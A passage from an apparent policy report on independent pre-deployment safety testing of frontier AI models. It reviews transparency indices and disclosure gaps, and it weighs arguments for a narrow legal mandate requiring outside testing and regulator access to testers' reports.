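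None of the five accounts names an outsider who confirmed a fix. Developers could fill this gap with little effort, since a retest may take the original tester only a day or two. Google is unusually candid about versions, disclosing in its report that outside groups tested an early preview and not the model that went on general release. Readers can use this to judge how far to trust the results. The Astra card covers by far the most questions, despite gaps in its account of the four firms' work.

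### Independent reviews of disclosure

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares how eight developers, three of them Chinese, have their models tested by outsiders, and how that testing compares with the EU Code's requirements. It is one indicator in the institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies on evidence the institute collects. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got some form of D. These grades also cover matters such as governance and information sharing, so they don't measure red-teaming alone.

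The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies between the two editions, which probably explains part of the fall. A company can be very open without building the most dangerous models, as IBM is. The index also gives a lot of weight to disclosures about training data and computing power, which are of little use for judging whether safeguards hold.

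Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. These scores are especially relevant to California, where the law now holds large developers to such policies.

None of the three reviews shows whether outsiders tested a particular model well. Charnock and colleagues' study of evaluators' access comes closest, but it relied on public documents and so was limited by the same gaps. To do better, a reviewer would need to ask the testers directly, and their contracts may not let them answer.

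### Should independent testing be mandatory?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without mandatory third-party verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report behind SB 53, which used the tobacco industry to show that companies can mislead the public despite the available evidence. Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds called for mandatory federal standards and independent testing.

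A mandate would also make testers less dependent on developers' goodwill. If testers had a legal right of access, or if a regulator assigned them, a developer couldn't easily punish them for a harsh report by withholding its next model.

The main objection is that nobody knows yet what a good rule would contain. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing test methods into law, but a weaker one against requiring independent testing.

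A report on a successful jailbreak could help attackers, and adding testers means more people know about it. But regulators can read the full report while the public gets a redacted one, as in the EU. The US framework is much more secretive. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders won't learn the criteria or even which companies take part. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry that hidden rules could give some companies a head start. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them, but the case for hiding the list of participants or the rules for choosing trusted partners seems much weaker.

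Four weeks of testing is a long delay for a company that releases a model every few months, though starting earlier would shorten it. A bad release can also be very disruptive. After Fable 5 launched, a dispute took it off the market for longer than most published testing windows last.

There are too few qualified testers. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law dropped the requirement. Critics already complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small organisations such as METR.

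The shortage may be easier to solve than it sounds. If ten developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed five people for 20 working days on each of the EU Code's four risks, testing would take 16,000 working days (10 × 4 × 5 × 20 × 4), or about 73 people working 220 days a year. The real number would be higher because launches cluster, and people with the right skills are rare, but governments could afford to train and pay a few hundred.

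The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The centres could also check the NSA's work, since under the order the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper acknowledges that this would add time and expense. The proposal is best suited to testing cyber capability, and other organisations would probably have to test for most other harms.

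The objection with the most evidence behind it is that these rules encourage box-ticking. A law that only requires developers to disclose whether a third party took part treats a three-day test the same as a three-month one, and a developer under time pressure will tend to buy the cheaper one. Requiring a fixed number of hours wouldn't help much, because testers can fill the hours with old attacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

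On balance, the case for a narrow mandate is good. It would apply to models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, let testers choose their methods, and require that a regulator receive the testers' full reports before release. The developer would have to publish answers to the nine questions and explain any omissions. These requirements wouldn't prevent a developer from commissioning a token test, but they would make it visible.

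Such a law would also have to specify what happens when testers find a serious problem just before a launch. None of the rules described here lets testers delay a release, and giving a private firm that power would create its own problems. The law could reasonably start by requiring the developer to respond in writing to each serious finding before the launch and send the regulator a copy.
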